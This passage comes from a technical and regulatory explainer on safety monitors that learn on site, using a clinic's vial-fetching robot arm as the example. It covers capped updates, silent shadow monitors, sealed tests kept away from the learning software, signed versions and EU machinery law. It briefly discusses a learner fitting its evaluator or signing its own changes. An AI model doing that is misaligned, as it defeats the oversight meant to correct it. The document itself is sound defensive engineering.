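With all 130 weights, the pull remains strong for situations the arm rarely meets, because there is little data to counteract it. It is weakest for whatever the arm does every day, including mistakes it repeats. Strengthening the pull helps little. When Jadhav and colleagues raised a to 1,000, AUROC on the real runs fell by 0.14, enough to cancel SFF's gain over the frozen monitor. Even with that setting, the score in the example eventually halves.

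A hard cap works differently. After each refit, the monitor measures the distance between the new weights θ and the maker's weights θ̄. If the distance exceeds a limit R, the monitor shrinks the change:

θ(capped) = θ̄ + R × (θ − θ̄) / ‖θ − θ̄‖

The score is a weighted sum of the features, so this also limits how much the score can change. If the length of the feature vector never exceeds B, no score can move by more than R × B. With R = 0.02 and B = 5, the limit is 0.1. The swing that scored 0.9 will then always score at least 0.8, which is above any threshold capped at 0.75. The threshold needs its own cap because raising it can prevent an alarm even if the score stays the same.

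The hard cap helps only where the factory monitor was right. If that monitor gave a crushed carton a score of 0.3, the cap preserves most of the mistake. A tight cap would probably also reduce the benefit of learning, as the strong pull did.

### Tightening freely, loosening with permission

A one-way rule lets the monitor become stricter by itself but requires approval before it becomes more lenient. Without that approval, the monitor cannot start accepting something it used to reject, no matter how many fetches follow.

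The rule is easy to get wrong. If SFF's threshold could fall by itself but needed approval to rise, it would sink until nearly every fetch set off an alarm. Lowering it only after a missed failure, to just below that failure's score, would be more careful but could still take it too low. If the arm missed three failures in a year, with scores of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.31, the threshold would end up near 0.3, where many good fetches would set off an alarm. One mistaken press of the "failed" button could do the same.

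A robot that stops constantly is useless, and it may also be unsafe, because the staff will look for a way to switch the monitor off. To prevent this, the maker can set a floor for the threshold, such as the level at which 20% of recorded good fetches would raise an alarm. When the threshold reaches the floor, it stays there and the arm sends a request for review.

Refitting a score usually raises it for some inputs and lowers it for others, so the new score can't simply be called stricter than the old one. The monitor can compute both the approved score and the new one, each with its own threshold, and raise an alarm if either is too high. This keeps every alarm the approved score would have raised, but it also produces the false alarms of both scores.

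### Running the new monitor silently

A new monitor can run beside the old one at first, unable to issue warnings or stop the robot, while the robot logs what both would have done. Zhou and colleagues distinguish accepting an update, which means later learning builds on it, from releasing it for physical use. A silent monitor can keep learning even though nobody has released it.

The extra computing is small, since SFF and a frozen monitor together need only about 3 milliseconds for each new plan. What the clinic gets in return is a short list of disagreements. An invented month of 300 fetches might look like this:

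| | New monitor raises an alarm | New monitor stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor raises an alarm | 9 | 21 |
| Old monitor stays quiet | 4 | 266 |

A reviewer can skip the 275 fetches that both monitors classify the same way and start with the 21 that only the new monitor would allow.

A month is too short to show that the new monitor catches failures. At a 2% failure rate, about six of 300 fetches fail. A monitor that misses 39% of all failures has about a 5% chance of catching all six. If the old monitor stops the arm when it raises an alarm, nobody learns how those 21 fetches would have ended.

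### A sealed test

The maker can stage and record dangerous failures that a month of use does not produce, and store the recordings on the robot where the learning software cannot read them. A new monitor has to raise an alarm on these recordings before it can replace the old one. Zhou and colleagues require the same separation for self-improving robots, whose improvement software must not be able to read, train on or modify the evaluator.

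*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes a strict form of this idea, which its authors call a *Seldonian algorithm*. The user states a limit on unsafe behaviour and a tolerated risk δ, and the algorithm has to satisfy

P(g(new version) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where g is positive if the version breaks the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) sets out the usual steps. The algorithm splits its data in two and uses one part to choose a candidate. On the other part, it calculates an upper limit on the candidate's unsafe behaviour that holds with high confidence. If that limit is too high, or the data are too few to tell, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

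Suppose the maker tolerates a monitor that misses 5% of dangerous episodes, and sets δ to 5%. A monitor that misses more than 5% has a probability below 0.95ⁿ of catching all of n independent episodes. That bound falls below δ at n = 59, so a candidate passes if it catches all 59. To allow one miss, the maker needs 93 recordings. At a 2% failure rate, the storeroom arm would take about ten months to produce 59 failures of its own.

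The main drawback of such tests is the wait for data. In the 2017 paper's diabetes example, the algorithm had to avoid making low blood sugar more common, and it began to return solutions regularly only after 100 to 150 days of data. The ordinary algorithm used for comparison always returned a solution, whether or not it was safe.

A monitor that only observes is easier to test than a policy in one respect, because it would not have changed the recorded episodes and the robot can score them again. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) has to estimate the safety of a new policy from episodes recorded under the old one, although the robot would have moved differently under the new policy.

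A pass on the recordings covers only the kinds of danger they contain. It is also weak evidence about software from elsewhere. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one trained by a third party's algorithm. A clinic that installs another company's policy still needs the gate.

### How repeated use wears the test out

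If the robot is given each version's score on the sealed episodes, later versions will gradually fit those episodes instead of the danger they represent. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), with n test episodes and k versions chosen without regard to earlier results, the error in measured performance is on the order of √(log k / n). If each version builds on earlier results, the error can reach √(k / n). For 100 versions and 500 episodes, these formulas give about 0.10 and 0.45.

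The paper also explains that the damage is usually much smaller in practice because successive models tend to be similar. The same should be true of a monitor that changes a little after each fetch. But this only describes typical behaviour, and a safety test needs a limit that also holds in bad cases.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes that the test should reveal only whether a candidate passed. Even that leaks some information. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) calculate that if every pass or fail can influence the next version, ten tests in a row can involve 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different versions. The crudest correction divides the tolerated 5% risk equally among all 1,023.

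Applied to the storeroom test, this correction gives the number of sealed failures that a candidate must catch without a miss:

| Tests | Results never influence the learning | Results influence the learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 10 | 104 | 194 |
| 365 | 174 | about 5,000 |

The methods that Feng and colleagues propose need less data than this, partly because each approval frees its share of the tolerated risk for later tests. The table still suggests a simple precaution, which is to have the silent monitor go on learning in exactly the same way whether its latest version passed or failed. This works only if the active monitor gives warnings without stopping the arm, because stopping the arm would change the data the silent one receives.

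The recordings also become less representative of the arm each year as its pads wear and its camera is moved, so a technician has to add new episodes. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed subset of the old ones so that people can compare early and late versions on the same recordings.

### Small steps in the wrong direction

A test can work perfectly and still let quality decline if it compares each version only with the one before. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, where each newly approved drug is slightly worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Their rule allowed an update to be up to 5 percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on another. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better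 on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version.

The rule allows every such step, yet two steps lower both measures by 1.25 points, and twenty lower them by 12.5. In the simulation, the rule that compared each version with the last approved one let both measures fall well below where they started. Rules that required a new version to pass a comparison with every earlier approved version limited the decline. The rule that compared new versions only with the original let the software lose most of its improvement.

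The stricter rules were slower to approve real improvements. When every proposal was a large step forward, one of them ended with a version about 4% behind the looser rule's. The stricter rules also failed when conditions changed so much that a bad update looked good at certain moments, and drift on a robot could cause similar changes. The researchers acknowledge that their two stricter rules cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. To get both lasting control and quick approval of improvements, they suggest that experts could review the software every couple of years, with an automatic rule approving changes in between. The storeroom arm would have to keep every approved version to compare each new monitor with all its predecessors, and it has room because each version takes up only about a megabyte.

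### Approval by a person on site

Some changes need a person's judgement. Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues built a monitor that retrains only when an operator tells it to (*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, 2026). It tracked the processor and memory use of seven programs behind a valet-parking service for four small driverless vehicles. When a software update changed what was normal, the monitor's F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.52.

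Three statistical tests checked for drift, and the system alerted the operator only when all three detected it, which took about ten minutes. The operator then started retraining on a mix of 60% new data and 40% old. F1 recovered to 0.65 on the new data and was 0.69 on the old, so the monitor had adapted to the new data without losing its performance on the old.

The result is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one service and one change, and they fed the system the correct labels instead of having a real operator supply them. To avoid swamping people with alarms, the system treats every alarm as false during retraining unless the expert confirms it. This would be risky in a clinic, because if a busy nurse confirmed nothing for a week, the monitor would be retrained as if all of that week's alarms had been false.

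A server can control when a connected device's model is updated. *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts* (Marinova, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, OCLADS. A small device with a camera sends its most suspicious images to a nearby server, which trains a new model and tests whether the latest images differ from the previous batch. The server sends the new model to the device only if it detects a difference. In one experiment, the server detected 39 of 54 changes and raised 35 false alarms, so it sent 74 updates over 755 batches.

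OCLADS reduces radio traffic, and its accuracy was close to that of a system that updated after every batch. But its test checks whether the data changed, not whether the new model is acceptable. It also compares only neighbouring batches, so it would probably miss slow wear. The experiments assumed correct labels and a perfect link. A clinic with an on-site server could use the same arrangement and run the sealed test there, where the robot's software can't reach it, but an arm with no server has to rely on people in the building instead.

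That person needs to see what would change, not just a message asking whether to install version 14. For a change to the slip warning, the screen could show the current limit (1.4 millimetres), the proposed one (1.6), the factory setting and the highest value the maker has tested. For a change to a learned score, it could play recordings of the 21 fetches that the new monitor would let pass, which would take three and a half minutes at ten seconds each. The screen should also compare the proposal with the factory version, because a person who sees only the latest change is as exposed to bio-creep as an automatic rule.

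The nurse can judge whether an arm came too close to somebody or brought the wrong box, but she cannot judge its grip on a vial from a video, so a technician should approve changes that affect the grip. If nobody answers a request, the change should not be made. A person who has to approve something every night will soon approve everything, so requests must be rare, perhaps once a month.

### Signatures, logs and going back

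The robot needs a way to tell an approved monitor from any other file, and a *digital signature* provides one. The approver uses a secret key to produce a code from the file, and the robot checks that code with a matching public key. If anyone alters the file, the check fails. The secret key has to stay off the robot, or the learning software could use it to sign its own changes to the monitor.

The Update Framework, a general design for secure software updates, divides the power to sign updates among several keys, so an attacker who steals fewer than a set number of them cannot get a false update accepted. Uptane, a standard for updating the software in cars, keeps information about that software in two separate stores. People sign the contents of one with keys kept offline, and an automated service uses the other to choose what each car installs. Uptane also covers updates delivered by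 USB drive, which is how most updates would reach the storeroom.

Both designs guard against attacks that use only genuine files. In a *rollback attack*, an attacker installs an old version with a known fault. In a *mix-and-match attack*, an attacker combines valid files that do not belong together. A robot could easily end up with mismatched files by accident. Many monitors read the policy's internal activations, so a monitor fitted to one policy may do little better than guessing with another. One signature should therefore cover the policy, the monitor, the gate and the fallback as a set.

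A signature shows who approved a file but not whether they were right to approve it, so the robot will install a bad monitor if a careless technician signs it. Uptane explicitly does not cover harmful code inside a trusted package or physical tampering with the computers.

Logs let people find such mistakes later. To make a log *tamper-evident*, the robot adds a short digital fingerprint to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. Somebody with full control of the robot could recalculate the whole chain, so the clinic should copy the latest fingerprint elsewhere, even onto paper. Each entry should link the versions in use to the physical conditions, interventions and outcomes, as Zhou and colleagues ask. The law may also require some of this logging.

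If an update goes badly, the robot can return to the last approved version, provided it has a protected copy. The maker has to sign the restored version as a new release, or the defence against rollback attacks will block it.Likewise, anything the monitor has learned since that version is lost. Zhou and colleagues point out that restoring old software cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. The restored monitor will still be calibrated for pads the robot no longer has.

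### One design, four cases

The safeguards fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. Here is one arrangement for the storeroom arm:

| Part | May change by itself | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: distance, speed, force and a 2 mm limit on slip | Nothing | Any change, signed by the maker |
| Slip warning, 0.4 mm above the running average | The average, up to 1.4 mm | A higher cap |
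| Learned failure score | A silent copy | Replacing the active version, after the sealed test and a technician's signature |
| Factory monitor, kept for comparison | Nothing | Any change, signed by the maker |

Nobody has tested this combination, so its behaviour in the following cases is a matter of reasoning from the parts.

Suppose pad wear increases slip by 0.002 millimetres per fetch, as before, and ignore the ordinary variation. The running average rises with slip until it reaches the cap, so the monitor gives no warnings at first. Warnings start after about 40 days, when slip passes 1.8 millimetres. The gate would begin to stop fetches after 50 days, at 2 millimetres, so the clinic has about ten days to get new pads. When the technician fits them, she also restores the factory average, which is appropriate again because the new pads return the hardware to its original condition.

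A cleaner might knock the camera a few centimetres to one side. In Jadhav and colleagues' simulations, shifts of this size raised the failure rate from 12% to 37% in one set of tasks and from 17% to 50% in another. Learning did not reliably help, as SFF improved AUROC by about 0.07 in two of the five tests and made almost no difference in the other three. Worse, if the gate uses the same camera to locate the nurse, its distances will be wrong, and its fixed limits will no longer match the real distances the maker tested. Before each fetch, the arm should check the camera against marks on the shelf and stay still if they appear out of place. The nurse can then push the camera back until the marks line up, so no learning is needed.

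When the clinic moves the arm to a new storeroom, the light, shelves and routes all change at once. SFF's false alarms were most frequent when several conditions changed together, and its learning did not help in the first runs after a switch. The tested ranges may not apply either, because the maker chose them for other shelves and perhaps other stock. A technician should treat the move as a new installation, keep the arm slow, check the gate's distances and record new successes and staged failures. The 1.8% false-alarm target from the earlier example requires at least 54 new successes. The silent monitor should keep what it learned in the old room, because resets did worse than continued learning in every comparison.

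In six months without contact, the arm makes about 1,800 fetches, of which about 36 fail at a 2% failure rate. The slip average changes within its range, and the silent monitor keeps learning. The silent monitor is run on the sealed test once a month. Six tests require 94 sealed failures instead of 59, and that number is enough only if the results do not influence the learning. A version that passes is not used until the technician reviews it, so the clinic has an outdated monitor until then.

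Updating the arm after a long period offline is harder because it may have missed a change of signing keys, a problem Uptane lists for vehicles. The technician's USB drive therefore has to carry every key change since the last visit, each signed with the key before it. The arm also needs a reliable clock. According to Uptane's deployment guide, a device whose clock runs far ahead will reject valid updates as expired, and one whose clock runs far behind may accept old ones. When an approval expires, the arm should stop installing anything new, but the gate and the last approved monitor should stay on while the arm is still fetching vials.

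## What law and safety standards allow a robot to change by itself

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, allows machines to learn on site but forbids them to change themselves in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. The maker therefore has to work out before the sale which changes those are. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006.

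A manufacturer shows that a machine complies by assessing it against the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation. No court has yet applied these rules to a learning monitor, so what follows is an interpretation of the text.

### Which robots the rules cover

The storeroom arm counts as machinery, which broadly means linked parts with a drive system, at least one of which moves, joined together for a specific application. Several kinds of robot fall outside the rules:

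- *Household appliances* are excluded if they are meant for domestic use and EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. Whether a laundry-folding robot counts as an appliance is open to argument.
- *Military and police machines* are excluded only if their makers designed them specially for that purpose. An ordinary arm in an army hospital's storeroom is still covered.
- *Research machines* are excluded if their makers designed them specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A year-long trial in a working clinic would probably not qualify.

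Machinery installed on seagoing ships is also excluded. The only mining machinery excluded is winding gear, so a disconnected robot working in a mine has to comply.

### Changes that could lead to a hazard

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then modify settings or rules where this "could lead to hazardous situations". The ban explicitly includes the machine's learning phase.

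Whether an update is legal therefore depends on what else protects people. In the earlier example, the threshold rose until the monitor stopped raising alarms about swings near the nurse's face. If that monitor were her only protection, section 1.2.1 would forbid the update. If the gate also had a fixed 30-centimetre limit, the clinic would lose some useful warnings, but the update would not put her in the arm's path.

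The word "could" makes the requirement strict, and section 1.2.1 gives no probability below which a change becomes acceptable. For slip, the maker can cite its tests with glass vials, which covered slips of up to 2 millimetres, but for a learned score it would need to prove a limit on the change or test each new version.

The ban also limits what a person on site can approve. Under Annex III, anyone who adjusts, maintains or repairs the machine is an operator, including the visiting technician. She can sign to record that a change passed the maker's test, but her approval does not make a hazardous change lawful.

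Another rule, in section 1.4.3, may be stricter. It requires that protective devices "be adjustable only by means of an intentional action", with no exception for harmless adjustments. A protective device is any device, other than a physical guard, that reduces risk, so a monitor that stops the arm when a person comes close probably qualifies. If the monitor's threshold changes by itself after every fetch, each change is hard to call an intentional action. The wording would not easily support a maker who argued that the intentional action was its decision to install the update rule.

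Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy must also have control systems that keep them within a defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. A gate can enforce the movement space with fixed coordinates. The defined task is harder to enforce for a VLA that accepts typed requests, because a nurse may ask for something the maker never considered. A disconnected arm needs a means of correction in the building, such as a protected copy of the last approved version.

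### Records and lost connections

Annex III requires a self-evolving machine to record data about its safety software's decisions and keep the data for one year. It also requires every machine to keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. Both logs are for showing compliance if an authority asks.

Even a small board can store the one-year record. The storeroom gate makes 1,000 checks per fetch, which add up to 3.65 million a year. At 100 bytes each, they take up about 365 megabytes.

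The five-year log fits on-site learning less well, because a version that the robot computes itself is not literally an upload. Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, closes most of this gap. It requires the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software or configuration, which on a plain reading includes a threshold that the robot changed itself. The machine must also be able to identify at any time the software it needs to operate safely. A robot arm that refits its monitor every evening therefore needs a new version label each time.

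SFF's small readout is easy to store. Its 130 weights take about 1 kilobyte, so saving a copy after each fetch adds up to less than 4 megabytes a year. Saving a 2.9-gigabyte policy every night is difficult because it would fill about a terabyte a year. The maker could instead log only a digital fingerprint of each version, which would prove that the policy had changed but would not let an investigator rerun the old one.

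Under Section 1.2.6, a failure of power or of the network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command. This rules out a design in which the arm relies on a server to detect people and carries on when the link drops. An arm with no network connection avoids that problem, but it can still lose power. The section also requires that pieces held by a machine do not fall, so the gripper needs a spring or a lock that keeps hold of a vial in a power cut.

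### When an outside body must assess the monitor

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must assess the products listed in Part A of Annex I. These include safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. They also include machines with such systems built in, though the notified body then assesses only those systems. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that a notified body is obligatory for everything in Part A.

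A device that detects people is in Part B if it has no self-evolving behaviour. Its maker can avoid using a notified body by fully applying European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The maker of a version that learns must use a notified body.

Much depends on whether a component performs a "safety function", which the Machinery Regulation defines as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A monitor that stops the arm near a person performs a safety function, but the policy that fetches boxes normally does not. A monitor that only warns performs one if the maker relies on the warning to keep somebody safe.

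The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of safety components under a different law, the AI Act, which has its own definition of the term. The possible safety functions include detecting abnormal system behaviour, triggering a safe stop, and detecting worn parts whose failure could hurt somebody. Quality control unrelated to safety does not count. By analogy, a monitor for worn gripper pads could be a safety component if a broken vial might injure the nurse, while one that only catches gloves of the wrong size would not be.

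DGUV, the umbrella organisation of German accident insurers, is more cautious about learned warnings. Its principle is that AI in assistance systems supports people but cannot count as a safety function. A 2025 article in its magazine, DGUV Forum, adds that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI systems are safe.

A learning monitor is also hard to assess because it keeps changing after the test. In one of the permitted procedures, an assessor examines a sample of the product, and the maker then ensures that every unit matches it. Learning monitors will match the sample on delivery, but a year later they will differ from it and from each other. A useful assessment therefore has to cover the update rule and its limits as well as the weights on the day of the test.

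### Changes the maker planned

A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment, and whoever carries it out takes on the legal duties of the manufacturer. A change after the sale is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

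If the clinic installs another company's policy that moves the arm much faster, and therefore has to wire a light curtain into the safety controls, it has probably made a substantial modification and legally become the manufacturer. It has done neither if the new policy works safely behind the existing gate.

Learning that the maker planned is never a substantial modification, but the maker's initial risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. A statement in the manual that the monitor adapts to its surroundings would be a poor substitute for that assessment.

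The definition can miss a monitor that gradually becomes too lenient without anyone planning it. This makes the robot more dangerous, but if the remedy is to restore the old threshold rather than add a guard, the change falls outside the definition. Section 1.2.1 still forbids the change, but on a disconnected robot somebody has to notice it first.

The table applies the rules to three kinds of on-site learning, in cases where the maker planned the learning and the policy itself performs no safety function.

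| Rule | Moving threshold | Refitted readout | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change that could lead to a hazard | Allowed within a tested range | Needs a proven cap or a test of each version | Allowed if fixed limits contain the hazards |
| Protective devices change only by intentional action | Doubtful if the monitor can stop the arm | Doubtful if the monitor can stop the arm | Does not apply |
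| Evidence of software changes | Each new value | Each new set of weights | Each new version |
| Notified body | Needed if the monitor ensures a safety function | Needed if the monitor ensures a safety function | Not needed for the policy |
| Substantial modification | No | No | No |

The policy changes the most but faces the fewest legal restrictions, because the law mostly applies to whatever protects people from it. This matches the engineering argument for putting a learning policy behind a fixed gate.

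### Does "self-evolving" include frozen models?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A monitor that learns on site clearly has it, at least in part, but there is dispute about whether a frozen monitor does.

Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification, argues that frozen models are included because they can respond flexibly to new inputs, regardless of when they acquired that ability. Its example is a trained neural network that detects anomalies in manufacturing equipment. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading, which would bring many more products to certifiers, and it refers to expert interpretations without naming any. Its shorter article, *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, claims only that such models "may" be included.

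The argument has some support in the Machinery Regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Recital 54 lists data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment. A frozen neural network depends on its data and is as opaque as one that is still learning.

The wording fits the narrower reading better. Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen monitor cannot learn, though it is debatable whether a trained network is "programmed" in the ordinary sense. The risk assessment rule also treats evolution as something that happens during the product's life, after the sale. And if every trained model were self-evolving, Annex I would not need to list both self-evolving behaviour and machine learning. *Control systems in the new regulation*,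 from the French technical reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, also treats them as separate properties.

There was still no official answer in November 2026. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act do not define the term, and a separate guide to the Machinery Regulation is still in preparation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a compliance software vendor's web page, tracks its progress. The Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November, including one on protection against corruption, but the drafting group had not fully agreed the text on AI safety functions. The Commission said in April that the finished guide will not be binding.

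On the narrow reading, a safety monitor can avoid the mandatory outside assessment only if it is frozen. On Intertek's reading, frozen and learning monitors both need the assessment, so a maker would have less reason to avoid learning.

### How the AI Act applies to machinery

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, because they would have overlapped with the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, describes the change as a late proposal that was contentious for a long time.

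The Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect, among other things, risk management, data governance, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents (Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, 2026). Monitoring after the sale will be awkward for the maker of a disconnected robot arm, who may receive data only when a technician visits.

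One of the requirements that the Commission must carry over, in Article 15 of the AI Act, applies to the problem of a monitor learning from its own verdicts. Developers of systems that continue to learn after sale must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Until the new rules apply, makers must rely on the Machinery Regulation's own text to address this problem. Between January 2027 and August 2028, a maker may therefore have to assess a learning monitor under rules that the Commission is still extending.

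### Approving a plan, or freezing the model

American medical device law has a more explicit route for planned changes. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. In its guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes can be automatic and can differ between sites.

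A storeroom arm is probably not a medical device, but the format would suit it. The plan could include the cap on the slip average and the sealed test for new failure scores. The main difference from the EU rules is that a regulator explicitly approves the limits on future changes. Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker covers planned changes in its risk assessment, and an outside body examines them only for certain products.

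European aviation guidance is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, and it excludes learning in operation. A developer can still improve a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version. That works for aviation, which has regular maintenance and detailed records, but a technician may visit the storeroom arm only once a year.

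### What the technical standards add

Standards can turn a general legal duty into something a maker can test. If a product meets a *harmonised standard*, a European standard whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In April 2026, participants in the Commission's expert group were concerned that existing standards covered the new requirements only in part, especially on AI. As a temporary substitute, the Omnibus lets makers rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once those exist.

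The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, sets clearer requirements for the reliability of safety functions, adds cybersecurity requirements, and includes limits, previously published separately, for robots that share a space with people. These help a maker design a fixed gate on speed, distance and force, but are less help with a learned failure score. The standard is for industrial robots, so a robot arm in a clinic is at best a borderline case.

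The closest document to a standard for learned safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. According to IBF Solutions, it is the first to set out a basis for developing and controlling AI-based safety functions, and it describes their risk factors and the available methods. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow with requirements, guidance and worked examples. Assessors could then check a product against those requirements, but meeting a technical specification does not by itself create a presumption that the product complies with EU law.

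### Do strict rules keep stale monitors in use?

Strict rules on learning may make robots less safe if makers respond by freezing monitors that ought to change. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's recitals, and outside assessment takes time and money. If "self-evolving" is read narrowly, a small company can avoid much of this by selling a frozen monitor. That monitor may lose much of its accuracy when conditions change, as Jadhav and colleagues found, or raise so many false alarms that staff switch it off.

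The law does not let a maker leave an ineffective monitor in place. Protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command", and the maker must aim to eliminate risk throughout the machine's foreseeable lifetime. Annex III also requires instructions that name the parts subject to wear and explain when to replace them. For the storeroom arm, replacing worn gripper pads is better than letting the monitor learn to treat the wear as normal.

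Makers can also lawfully let a robot learn on site without requiring a safety device to adjust itself. They can retrain its policy behind fixed limits, adapt warnings that nobody relies on for safety, or let a silent monitor learn until a technician installs it.

This reply works less well for a learned score that can stop the arm. Such a score may need frequent updates, section 1.4.3 may forbid the robot from making them by itself, and no fixed limit can replace the score when the danger is the wrong drug in the tray. Until regulators accept an approved update rule as an intentional action, a cautious maker would use the score to alert the nurse to check the label, and use checks that do not learn, such as a barcode reader, for automatic stops.
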